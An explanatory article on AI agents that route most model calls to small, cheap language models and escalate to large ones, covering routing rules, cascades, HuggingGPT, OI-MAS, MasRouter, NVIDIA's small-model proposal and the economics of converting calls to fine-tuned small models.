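# AI agents that use small models by default and large models on demand

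## How a mixed-size agent works and when escalation saves money

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. The program sends the model a task, and the model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries out the action and sends back the result, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. One task can take ten calls or a hundred. Providers charge for each call by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. Their most capable models cost many times more per token than their cheapest.

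Many of an agent's model calls are easy. A mixed-size agent sends most of them to a small, cheap model and uses a large one only when a rule, a trained router (a model that chooses which model to use) or the small model itself selects it. Escalation means bringing in the large model after the small one has started. Whether escalation saves money depends on how many calls are easy and how well the agent can identify them.

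### A bug fix in thirteen calls

An agent fixing a reported software bug, for example, starts with only the report and a copy of the project's code. To find the fault, it lists the folders, searches for a function named in the report and opens a likely file. Then it might write a short script that reproduces the bug, edit the code, rerun the script, run the project's tests and submit the change. Each of these is a step, which consists of one model call, the action it leads to and the result. No single call could do all this, because the agent can't choose a file until the search has returned, or confirm that the edit works until the tests have run.

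*TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for choosing a model for each call, analyzes one such fix in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The agent needed 13 calls. The researchers sorted eleven models into four tiers by price and capability, then looked for the cheapest tier that could handle each call. Costs are in US cents.

| Call | Cheapest sufficient tier | Tokens read per call | Cost with top tier throughout | Cost with cheapest sufficient tier |
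|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | lower middle | 1,321–1,744 | 1.62 | 0.08 |
| 3–4 | upper middle | 1,846–2,502 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 5 | bottom | 3,287 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 6 | upper middle | 4,103 | 1.31 | 0.10 |
| 7 | bottom | 4,512 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 8 | upper middle | 4,612 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 9–11 | top | 4,921–5,591 | 2.32 | 4.97 |
| 12–13 | bottom | 5,653–5,864 | 1.15 | 0.28 |

Three of the thirteen calls needed the top tier, which held Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Routing, or choosing a model for each call, cut the bill from 9.5 cents to 5.8 cents, 86% of which went to those three calls.

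The token column shows where an agent's money goes. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent resends the whole history with each one: its instructions, the bug report, and every earlier action and result. The history here grew to only 5,864 tokens, but with the top tier used throughout, the model read about 51,000 tokens over the 13 calls and wrote about 1,400. If each step adds a similar amount of text, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens read.

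Providers reduce the cost of rereading with a prompt cache, which stores the computation for text a model has already read. In a growing conversation, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching*, each request reads the earlier turns from the cache and writes only the new ones to it. For Claude Opus 5.5, a million tokens cost $4 as ordinary input, $5 to write to the cache and 20 cents to read back. But only the model that produced the stored computation can use it. In its guide to the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic says that after a change of model, the new one has to process the full request again, even though the text is the same. This is why calls 9 to 11 cost twice as much in the routed run. The top-tier model started call 9 with an empty cache, and writing the history to it cost 3.1 cents, more than half the routed bill.

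The SymPy fix was relatively easy. Yang and colleagues examined 336 steps from 40 bug-fixing tasks and found that half needed the top tier, while the bottom tier could handle 94. Testing and debugging steps needed one of the two upper tiers 72% of the time, compared with 50% for steps that edited code and 49% for steps that searched for files (these shares include some tasks other than bug fixing). In tasks where the model only had to call a software function correctly, the bottom tier was enough for 239 of 248 steps.

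To get these labels, the researchers started from runs in which a top-tier model had fixed the bug. They swapped a cheaper model into one step at a time and reran the task to see whether it still passed without extra calls. The search skipped steps that Opus 4.6 had judged too hard to downgrade, so "half" may be somewhat high. The error is probably small, because a human reviewer who checked 34 of the bug-fixing steps found only one that a cheaper tier could have handled.

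In *AgentRouter*, Paul and Nandy (2026) report a much lower figure, with 14% of all steps and 26% of code-generation steps needing the top of four model tiers. However, their agents ran short workflows whose steps were known in advance, and their best model was GPT-4o. They also graded each step on its own output, whereas Yang and colleagues checked whether the whole task still succeeded. The figure of one half is the better guide for bug fixing. Both figures will become outdated because they apply only to the models tested, and a better cheap model can handle steps that previously needed a higher tier.

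### What counts as small

The bottom tier in Yang and colleagues' benchmark included Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It also included DeepSeek V3.2, which has a low price but some 670 billion parameters.

Studies define "small" differently. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) sets the range at about 1 to 12 billion parameters, with the occasional model near 20 billion, while NVIDIA's researchers go by whether a model runs on a consumer device. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines "weak" and "strong" by cost and capability, regardless of parameter count. That definition is the practical one for models with published prices but no published size. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and $8 for Claude Fable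 5.2, eighty times as much.

A small model can also be specialised for one subject. In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) chose between Qwen 2.5 models trained for mathematics and others trained for code, so the subject of a question largely determined the choice of model. The price gap between small and large models is the first thing to compare across studies, because it determines how many unnecessary escalations a system can afford.

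### Four decisions

A mixed-size agent can choose a model once for the whole task, once for each subtask, or again at every step. Subtasks have their own objectives, such as locating the bug or checking the fix. Dividing the work more finely lets the agent give more of it to a cheap model, but Paul and Nandy point out that a subtly wrong result from a cheap model becomes part of the expensive model's input at the next step.

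A mixed-size agent also needs a way to pick the model. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes methods that range from simple thresholds, which need no training, to classifiers trained on past results and policies that learn by trial and error. Yang and colleagues tried asking a very capable model, Opus 4.6, to choose. They gave it a description of the eleven models and their success rates, and it assigned the top tier to only 7 of the 147 steps that needed it. It underrated at least one step in each of the 40 tasks. They tested only one model with one prompt, so the result doesn't rule out the approach. When they instead used a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, trained on their step labels, the agent solved 75 of 100 other bugs for $25.66 in model fees. Opus 4.6 working alone solved 74 for $54.73.

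The router can choose a model at three points. Before the work starts, it has only the task description, and Son and colleagues note that two bug reports can read alike even when one requires fixing a typo and the other requires rewriting several modules. During the work, it can watch for signs of trouble. After an answer, it can check the answer, as a cascade does. A cascade is a policy that runs the small model first, checks its answer and calls a larger model if the check fails.

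An agent that waits longer has better evidence about whether it needs the large model. But according to Lei and Huang (2026) in *TACIT-Switch*, switching too late may leave the large model little chance to recover, while switching too early loses the savings. They tested a router that adds up warning signs, such as repeated and invalid actions, and switches once the total is high enough. On 274 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent navigates through text, the agent solved 159 with this router and 137 when it switched at a fixed step, at similar cost.

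The last decision is what the large model does once the agent calls it. In a consultation, it only gives advice, and the small model keeps control. In a handover, it takes control for a few steps or for the rest of the task. A handover can continue from where the small model stopped, as in Lei and Huang's system, or start again from the original request. Restarting discards work already paid for, but Son and colleagues do it partly because a strong model that reads a weak model's reasoning tends to pick up its mistakes.

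### The routing rule

Under most of these designs lies one comparison. Let *r*₁ be the estimated chance that the small model succeeds and *c*₁ its cost, and let *r*₂ and *c*₂ be the same for the large model. Choose the small model when

*r*₁ − λ*c*₁ > *r*₂ − λ*c*₂

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much cost matters. It converts money into probability of success, so 1/λ is the amount of money a solved task is worth to the user.

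SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, scored by whether the fix passes the project's tests. Son and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini solved 55.6% of them at about 3 cents a task, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% at about 78 cents. A router using only these averages would pick Gemini 3 Pro when λ is below 0.2 per dollar, that is, when a fixed bug is worth more than about $5.

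A useful router estimates *r*₁ and *r*₂ separately for each task. As an invented example, suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The small model solves 95% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, while the large model solves 97% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones. The small model costs 1 unit and the large model costs 20.

| λ | Easy tasks go to | Hard tasks go to | Mean cost | Solved |
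|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.001 | large | large | 20 | 83.5% |
| 0.001 to 0.026 | small | large | 10.5 | 82.5% |
| above 0.026 | small | small | 1 | 57.5% |

These three options form a Pareto frontier because, for each one, no other option is both cheaper and at least as good. Sending half the tasks to the large model at random would also cost 10.5 but solve only 70.5%, well below the frontier. Real tasks vary more finely in difficulty, so the options lie close together along a curve, and raising λ moves the system towards its cheaper end.

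Dekoninck and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for routing. For any average budget, some value of λ gives the highest expected success, with ties broken by a weighted coin toss. The proof assumes that the estimates of quality and cost are accurate. If they are wrong, the rule can consistently pick the wrong model.

### An invented cascade

In a cascade, the estimate is a check made after the small model answers. In an example with invented numbers, the small model costs 1 and solves 70% of tasks, and the large model costs 20. The check is free, catches 80% of the small model's failures and wrongly rejects 10% of its successes. When the check rejects an answer, the large model starts the task from scratch. It solves 70% of the tasks that the small model fails and 97% of those that the small model solves.

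Out of 100 tasks, the small model fails 30, and the check catches 24 of those failures. The check also rejects 7 of the 70 good answers, so 31 tasks escalate. Every task costs 1 and 31% cost a further 20, so the mean cost per task is 1 + 0.31 × 20 = 7.2. The check lets through 63 good answers. The large model then solves 16.8 of the 24 failed tasks and 6.8 of the 7 that the small model had already solved, so the agent solves 86.6% of tasks in total. The large model alone would cost 20 per task and solve 88.9%.

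The cascade costs 64% less than using the large model for everything, and its success rate is 2.3 points lower. Switching from the cascade to the large model costs about 550 per extra task solved, as much as 28 runs of the large model. Switching from the small model alone to the cascade costs only about 37 per extra task solved. Sharma and Mehta recommend a simpler measure, total cost divided by the number of successes, but it can mislead. It comes to 1.4 for the small model alone, 8.3 for the cascade and 22.5 for the large model, so the small model scores best even though it fails 30 tasks in 100. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding 60 cents to the cost for every unsolved bug.

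Now keep both models as they are and change only the check.

| Check | Failures caught | Successes rejected | Escalated | Mean cost | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 30% | 7.0 | 91.0% |
| As above | 80% | 10% | 31% | 7.2 | 86.6% |
| Lenient | 40% | 10% | 19% | 4.8 | 78.2% |
| Trigger-happy | 80% | 50% | 59% | 12.8 | 85.8% |
| Random | 31% | 31% | 31% | 7.2 | 75.9% |

With the random check, the cascade escalates as often and costs the same as with the original check, but it solves almost 11 fewer tasks in 100. The check that escalates too readily nearly doubles the cost, and the cascade solves slightly fewer tasks. With a perfect check, the cascade solves more tasks than the large model alone, because it keeps the small model's solutions to the 2.1 tasks in 100 that the large model would fail.

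A cascade costs less than the large model alone as long as the share of tasks it escalates stays below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs per task of the small and large models. That limit is 95% here, but it would be only 50% if the large model cost twice as much as the small one. A check that calls a model adds its cost to every task and lowers the limit.

Experiments by Dekoninck and colleagues also show that a cascade's gains depend on the quality of the check. They scored each strategy by the area under its curve of success against cost. For software bugs they used the benchmark's own tests, which amount to a perfect check, and with ten models their cascade scored 53.2, against 40.5 for mixing models at random. For exam-style questions the only check was an estimate based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words, and the gain over random mixing shrank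 to between 0.6 and 3.6 points. A simpler cascade used only the pass or fail result, so it kept escalating until a model passed. With ten models it scored 38.5, worse than random mixing, even with a perfect check. Dekoninck and colleagues' cascade also considers whether the next model is likely to do better, so it can give up on a task.

An agent fixing a new bug doesn't have the benchmark's tests. It has to either write its own, which Dekoninck and colleagues think is often easier than fixing the bug, or judge the small model's work on weaker evidence.

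## HuggingGPT and OI-MAS: splitting a goal and assigning the parts

A router compares models for a task that is already defined, but a large goal must first be split into tasks. HuggingGPT, from 2023, lists every subtask before any of them starts and then finds a model for each. OI-MAS, from January 2026, instead selects the next kind of work and the size of model to use for it at each turn.

### HuggingGPT's four stages

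*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as an orchestrator, a model that splits a goal into parts and calls other models to do them. The aim was more to extend what ChatGPT could do than to save money. Most language models at the time handled only text, while Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, offered specialist models that could caption pictures, detect objects or produce speech.

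In one HuggingGPT example, the user supplies a picture of an invoice number and asks the system to read it. In the planning stage, ChatGPT receives the request, a list of 24 supported task types and a few sample requests with correct plans. It returns a task list in a fixed format that a program can parse. Each entry gives the task's type, its ID, its inputs and the IDs of any tasks it depends on.

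| Number | Task type | Depends on | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Image to text | nothing | the picture |
| 1 | Text to speech | task 0 | the output of task 0 |

The next step is choosing a model for each task. The program keeps only the Hugging Face models of the right type, ranks them by downloads and shows ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few. ChatGPT picks one and gives a reason. In this example, it chose a Microsoft model for recognising printed text and a Facebook model for speech.

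The program then executes the list, running tasks that don't depend on each other at the same time. In this example, the text model returned "INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305". ChatGPT's plan had a placeholder for that text, which the program replaced with the real output before starting the speech model. Finally, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and the results, and writes an answer. Here, it gave the user the invoice number and the audio file.

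A longer request was for the pose of a person in a photo, a new image in the same pose, and a spoken description. ChatGPT split it into six tasks, and the image generator could run only after the pose detector had finished.

Processing the invoice took two calls to specialist models and four to ChatGPT: one to plan, two to select models and one to answer. Every request needs the large model, and each additional subtask adds a selection call. Shen and colleagues list the time these calls take as a limitation.

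### How good the plans were in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested several language models as planners. GPT-4 labeled 1,450 requests that needed a single task, and human experts labeled 46 harder ones, of which 24 needed a sequence of tasks and 22 needed a branching plan.

| Planner | Single task | Sequence | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | 6.5% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Vicuna-7b | 23.9% | 7.5% | 10.1% |
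| GPT-3.5 | 52.6% | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4 | supplied the labels | 41.4% | 58.3% |

The scoring checked the task types but not their inputs, so a plan that ran the right task on the wrong file still counted as correct.

Three human experts also judged the full system on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, 91% of plans could run, but only 78% made sense for the request. The choice of models made sense 84% of the time, and 63% of requests succeeded. If planning and selection errors are independent, both stages would go right for about 66% of requests (78% × 84%). That is close to the 63% success rate, so these two stages would account for most of the failures. With Vicuna-13b, a small open model, 79% of plans could run, but only 16% of requests succeeded.

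These percentages describe models from 2023 and are a poor guide to how well current ones plan. No stage sends work back, so if the plan is wrong, the specialists carry it out anyway. A better planner makes this less common but doesn't prevent it. Shen and colleagues compare this design with agents such as AutoGPT, which choose each task after seeing the last result. Those agents need many more calls and can get stuck in a loop, while a plan made in one call always ends, though it may be wrong.

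The final stage is also not a reliable check. When asked about an animal in a picture, one specialist identified a tiger and another described a zebra. A third rated "sitting" at 83% and "laying down" at 74%. ChatGPT answered that the animal was a tiger laying down, with 77.8% confidence in the posture, a number none of the specialists had produced. *TaskBench* (2023), a follow-up benchmark, tests planners more systematically, using a graph that records which tools depend on which others.

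### OI-MAS chooses again at every turn

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built OI-MAS, a multi-agent system. An "agent" in this research area is often just a model call with its own role, such as writing an answer or criticising one, and several agents work on the same question.

At the start of each turn in OI-MAS, a small trained network called the role router reads the original question and the work so far, then gives every available role a probability. It selects roles from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to at least 0.3, so a turn can use one role or several. One of the options, EarlyStop, ends the process. A second network, the model router, then reads the same input together with each selected role and picks the model with the highest probability. The process lasts at most four turns.

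Wang and colleagues gave the system four models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. They priced the models at 16 to 88 cents per million tokens, so the largest cost only five and a half times as much as the smallest.

For a question about mixing acids and bases, OI-MAS first selected a Decomposer and a Generator. The router assigned the 3B model to the Decomposer, which only had to sort the substances and possible reactions. It assigned the 70B model to the Generator, which had to set up the calculation, where a mistake would make every later step wrong. In the next turn, a Refiner on Qwen2.5-7B revised the solution and a Verifier on Llama 3.1 8B checked it. An Ensembler, also on Qwen2.5-7B, then determined the final answer, and OI-MAS stopped.

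The two routers learn by trial and error. Training minimises

−*r* + λ Σ (*confidence* × *cost*)

where *r* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the calls made. Without the confidence term, this is the routing rule applied to a whole series of calls. Confidence is the average log-probability that a model assigned to the tokens it wrote, rescaled to between 0 and 1 so that different models are comparable. A call with confidence 0.9 therefore carries three times the penalty of an equally expensive call with confidence 0.3. When a model is sure of its output, the router learns to try something cheaper in similar states. When it is unsure, the router can spend more.

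Confidence affects the router only during training. After that, the router chooses a model from the question, the work so far and the role, and a low-confidence answer doesn't by itself trigger a switch to a larger model. When Wang and colleagues removed the confidence term, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.5% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and from 91.6% to 87.4% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Costs also fell, by 6% and 8% respectively.

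OI-MAS averaged 78.2% across those two benchmarks and three others, which cover school arithmetic, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Llama 3.1 70B alone averaged 68.7%, and the best rival system, which used the 70B model for every role, averaged 73.5%. On average over four of the benchmarks, OI-MAS cost between 17% and 78% less than the other multi-agent systems. Its routers also worked without retraining on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. OI-MAS solved 91.5% of them, while the next-best system solved 89.6% and cost more than twice as much.

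All of these benchmarks consist of self-contained questions, so they don't test whether the routers can manage a long bug fix with dozens of files and tool results in the history. Wang and colleagues describe OI-MAS as the first system to choose both a role and a model at every step, but *TRINITY* (2025) described a coordinator that does this a month earlier, with three roles called Thinker, Worker and Verifier.

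### MasRouter fixes the team in advance

*MasRouter* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes all of these choices before work begins. A trained network uses only the question to choose how the agents will collaborate, for example in a chain or a debate. It then sets the number of agents, up to six, gives each agent one of 26 roles and assigns the models. The rest of the team stays the same even if the first agent finds the question easier than expected or makes a mistake.

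MasRouter chose from a pool of four fairly cheap models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. It averaged 85.9% on five benchmarks, while the best single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 80.5%. It cost less than most other multi-agent systems but more than a single call. On MBPP, it scored 84.0% for $1.04, while Claude 3.5 Haiku alone scored 73.4% for $0.15.

MasRouter did less well in later reruns with other models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it scored 77.3% on MBPP, the same as Llama 3.1 70B alone. In *MASA*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran it with Qwen3 models, allowing three attempts per problem. It scored 81.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 78.6% for the strongest single model in the pool. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 70.8%, compared with the single model's 91.7%. On SciCode, a benchmark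 of scientific programming, it solved 1 of 65 main problems for $41.63, while the single model solved 6 for $10.49. Both groups were promoting competing systems and some of the tests were small, but the results show that a fixed team doesn't always beat its best member.

### What the systems assume about splitting

HuggingGPT works only if a request can be split into known task types and the split is clear from the request's wording. Reading an invoice aloud meets both conditions, but the SymPy bug fix doesn't because its steps depended on earlier results. MasRouter assumes that a question's difficulty and the kinds of expertise it needs can be judged from the question itself. OI-MAS assumes only that the work so far is enough to tell which role would help next.

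OI-MAS barely splits the goal. Apart from the Decomposer, most of its roles work on the same question, writing, criticising or correcting an answer. In the chemistry example, dividing the work still left one hard part for the 70B model. NVIDIA's proposal to build agents from small models makes the bolder assumption that most subtasks become simple enough for small models once a goal has been split. RSI-Router learns which subtasks a small model can handle, and it finds those subtasks in records of past runs instead of using a planner to create them.

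### Separating the two gains

HuggingGPT's experiments can't show how much of the gain came from splitting the goal and how much from choosing models, because a planner without specialist models couldn't have processed an image. OI-MAS's experiments come closer to separating the two, because Wang and colleagues ran a version that kept the roles but used the 70B model for all of them.

| Setup | MedQA | MBPP |
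|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 74.8% | 77.3% |
| OI-MAS roles, all using the 70B model | 81.5% | 93.3% |
| OI-MAS roles with routed models | 79.0% | 91.6% |

The roles account for all of the gain in accuracy. Choosing models lowered accuracy slightly but cut costs by 43% on MedQA and 46% on MBPP. The scores are consistent with tests of 119 questions, so choosing models led to three fewer correct answers on MedQA and two fewer on MBPP, which could be due to chance. The roles led to 19 more correct answers on MBPP.

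Splitting the work accounts for only part of that gain. A system with several roles also makes more calls, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of the MBPP improvement to the Verifier, which benefits from running the code. A fairer comparison would give the 70B model, working alone, the same number of calls and let it run its code.

In Yue and colleagues' tests on MBPP, most of the gain in accuracy again came with the workflow. GPT-4o mini scored 72.2% alone and 82.2% in AFlow, a system that searches for a good workflow and here used only that model. MasRouter's mixed team of models scored 84.0% and cost 40% less than AFlow. Yue and colleagues also replaced each of MasRouter's choices with a random one. Choosing the models at random lowered accuracy the most, from 75.4% to 71.1% on competition mathematics. But Gemini 1.5 Flash alone scored 74.4%, so most of that difference came from avoiding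 the weaker models.

Model choice can also improve accuracy when the largest model isn't the best at every part. *LLMRouter* (2026) provides the cleanest of these tests of model choice because it kept the multi-agent structure fixed and changed only which model handled each call. Six of seven trained routers beat using the largest model throughout, and the best averaged 76.5, compared with 71.5 for the largest model. Lin and colleagues report a larger gain with recent models from four families. Their system solved 18 of SciCode's 65 main problems, compared with 12 for the best single model, at less than half the cost. But it also merges and splits steps as it goes, so the result combines the effects of model choice and of changing the steps.

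Using separate agents may help less than it appears to. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model play every role in a single conversation. With GPT-4o mini, this matched the multi-agent version on most benchmarks and, by their estimate, cost less because the model could reuse its prompt cache. Combining GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku was usually no better than the best workflow that used only one of the two models.

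The gain also depends on how capable the models are. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) compared multi-agent systems with single agents using the same model. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the multi-agent version led by 19 points with Qwen2.5-7B but by only 2 with the newer Qwen3.5-27B. On the hard constraints of a travel-planning benchmark, it led by 16 points with GPT-4o mini and trailed by 23 with Qwen3.5-27B. OI-MAS's large gain from roles came with Llama 3.1 70B, which was released in 2024, as were GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

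## NVIDIA's proposal to build agents from small models

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (June 2025, later revised), Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA propose building agents from small models and calling a large one "selectively and sparingly", a simpler policy than a trained router. The position paper relies on arguments, estimates and other people's results. Belcak and colleagues claim that small models are powerful enough for the calls agents make, suit those calls better than large models do, and are "necessarily" cheaper for the vast majority of them.

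NVIDIA's researchers define a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent, and they call every other model large. In 2025, they were comfortable counting most models under 10 billion parameters as small. They preferred a test based on devices because a fixed parameter count soon goes out of date. *A Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, which counted as large in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than many small models have today.

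Under this definition, the models that count as small become more capable every year. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier (*Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*). The definition is less useful for a hosted model whose developer doesn't publish its size, because nobody outside the company can tell what device it would fit on.

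### What small models can already do

As evidence that small models are capable, Belcak and colleagues cite results from seven model families, two of them NVIDIA's own. Most of the results come from the models' own developers. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on commonsense reasoning and code generation while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools.

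Most of these results measure one skill at a time, but an agent needs to make many correct calls in a row. Small agents fall further behind large ones as tasks get longer. The paper on SALE, a system for choosing between agents, later measured this widening gap.

The small models in NVIDIA's proposal are out of date. In November 2026, the comparison site LLM Reference, in *Best Small Language Models Under 10B Parameters (2026)*, listed Qwen3.5-9B at 82.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The older Gemma 2 9B, which is about the same size, scored 52.1%.

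Qwen3.5-9B was also in the bottom tier of Yang and colleagues' benchmark, which gives a better idea of how such models perform inside an agent. That tier was good enough for nearly all function-calling steps but for little more than a quarter of bug-fixing steps. Even these results may overstate what small models can do, because the tier also included DeepSeek V3.2, which is far too big for a consumer device.

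### Narrow work in a fixed format

An agent's instructions confine a general model to a small part of what it can do. Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model trained on just that part would suffice. Their argument is convincing when the whole task is narrow, such as copying a date from an invoice. It is less convincing for a coding agent. The agent may have only a few commands for reading, editing and running code, but a command to open a file looks the same whether choosing the file was easy or required understanding the bug.

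Ordinary code reads much of a model's output, so an agent can fail if the model returns XML when the code expects JSON (both are formats for structured data). Belcak and colleagues also expect a small model trained on one format to make this kind of mistake less often than a general model that can produce many.

However, developers can also enforce a format with constrained decoding, in which the software running the model blocks any next token that would break the format. This works for large models as well as small ones, so it removes a weakness of small models without giving them an advantage.

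### Tracing the 10-to-30-fold saving

Belcak and colleagues say that latency, energy use and computation are 10 to 30 times lower when serving a model with 7 billion parameters than one with 70 to 175 billion. One of the four sources they cite, Microsoft's *Explore AI models* (2024), says that small models cost less to run but gives no ratio. It also recommends large models for generating and analysing code, which many agents do routinely.

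*Small language models vs. large language models*, a blog post by Invisible, a company that helps clients deploy such models, compares list prices. In its example, a request costs 9 cents with GPT-4 and 0.04 cents with Mistral 7B, a ratio of 225. This ratio measures what customers pay and is weak evidence of differences in latency, energy use or computation. The other two citations are an article on energy use and a survey of about 160 papers, *Small Language Models (SLMs) Can Still Pack a Punch* by Subramanian, Elango and Gungor (2025).

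The figure is still plausible for computation. A standard language model uses all its parameters for every token, so a model with 10 to 25 times as many parameters needs roughly 10 to 25 times as much computation. But many newer large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V3.2 uses about 37 billion, only about five times as many as a 7-billion-parameter model. Prices can differ by much more than computation does, as with the eighty-fold gap between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

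In their October 2025 survey, Sharma and Mehta also give a saving of 10 to 30 times, but for the cost per successful call. Their table implies smaller savings. An 8-billion-parameter model costs 0.11 times as much per success as the large model, a nine-fold saving, and a cascade that falls back on a large model costs 0.18 times as much, a saving of less than six-fold. These values aren't measurements either. They call them "representative" and tell readers to fill in their own.

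### The objections

Belcak and colleagues say the most common objection to their position is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. They reply that studies of model size usually keep the design fixed, while small models benefit from designs suited to their size. They add that developers can fine-tune a small model for the task or let it reason for longer. They also argue that agents break problems into subtasks so simple that broad understanding adds little.

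The reply about fine-tuning is the best of these because fine-tuning adds task knowledge that a general model may lack. Longer reasoning reduces the saving, and a model that costs a tenth as much per token saves nothing if it writes ten times as many. The reply about simple subtasks depends on the agent having already split the problem well, and HuggingGPT rarely succeeded when a small model did the planning.

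But under the routing rule, a small model only has to come close enough to the large one that its lower cost makes up for the difference in performance. Even if large models remained better at every task, an agent might still do best to use small ones for most calls.

Serving costs are a harder problem. A provider with thousands of customers can keep its machines busy, while a company's own specialised model may sit idle between calls. The company also has to pay for setup and maintenance staff. Belcak and colleagues reply that scheduling software is improving and setup costs are falling, but they accept the objection as valid. They say that the answer depends heavily on the case and conclude that "the jury is still out", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that small models are necessarily cheaper.

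In an invented example, a company pays $48 a day for a machine to run its own small model, and each call to a large model would cost 1 cent. The company breaks even at 4,800 calls a day. If a provider also offers a general small model at an eightieth of the large model's price, the company would need 384,000 calls a day to break even against that option. Below that volume, its own model is worth running only if it is more accurate or keeps data in-house.

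Adapters make idle machines less of a problem. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model to specialise it. The model's original weights stay unchanged, so several specialists can share one base model and one machine.

Belcak and colleagues also concede that the industry may stay with large models because it started with them. Investment in cloud infrastructure for these models reached $57 billion in 2024, ten times the size of the market for the model services agents use. They think the advantages of small models could plausibly overcome this head start, but they don't predict when. They also attribute the slow adoption of small models to benchmarks that reward general ability and to a lack of publicity for small models.

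Owais Kazi, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, similarly told the technology news site The Stack that companies underuse small models because of "a mismatch between perception and reality". Another possible reason is that a failed task can cost a company more than it would save by using a small model.

### Converting one type of call

An agent that runs on a large model produces training data for small models that could replace the large one. Each call pairs a carefully written prompt with an answer, so a log of the calls contains examples of exactly the work a small specialized model would take over. Belcak and colleagues describe the conversion to small models in six steps.

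A hypothetical online shop's support agent uses a large model to turn each customer's email into a short record of the order number, the type of request (refund, replacement, delivery or other) and the number of items.

1. **Log the calls.** The shop records every prompt, answer and tool call, apart from calls in which the model talks directly with a person. It encrypts the logs, limits who can read them and removes details that show where they came from.
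2. **Clean the data.** Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb. At 1,000 emails a day, collecting them takes between 10 and 100 days. The shop removes names, addresses and card numbers. If it masks order numbers, it has to put the same made-up number in the email and the record, or the small model won't learn to copy them.
3. **Cluster the calls.** Software groups similar prompts and actions to find recurring tasks. Emails that look alike can still differ in difficulty, so a customer who hints at legal action might land in the same cluster as routine refunds.
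4. **Pick candidate models.** The shop compares small models on their ability to follow instructions, the length of text they can read, their licences and the memory they need.
5. **Fine-tune.** The shop trains a candidate on the cleaned examples, which Belcak and colleagues say takes only a few GPU-hours. It can also use distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the large model's outputs.
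6. **Repeat.** The shop retrains the small model and the router as new products and new kinds of request appear.

Training the small model on the large model's answers also teaches it the large model's mistakes. Belcak and colleagues suggest filtering the examples by whether the whole job succeeded. This helps, but it can keep bad steps from jobs that succeeded and discard good steps from jobs that failed.

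Sharma and Mehta add a trial to the six steps. Before the small model takes over, it processes a copy of the live traffic without being able to change anything. The shop would then switch only if the cost per success and the share of valid outputs were no worse than before.

After the switch, it would return to the old model if valid outputs fell by more than 2 percentage points, executable calls fell by more than 3 points, or the slowest responses became more than 20% slower. These tests would not detect an error such as the new model recording replacements as refunds. Someone has to compare a sample of records with the emails to find that.

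### Falling prices shorten the payback

The price of AI is falling so quickly that a conversion has little time to pay for itself. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

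The price falls fastest for a newly reached level of performance, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold decline a year. It also cites earlier work that found yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. The exact rate is therefore uncertain. Epoch AI's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so they don't measure the cost of a long agent task with its retries and tool calls.

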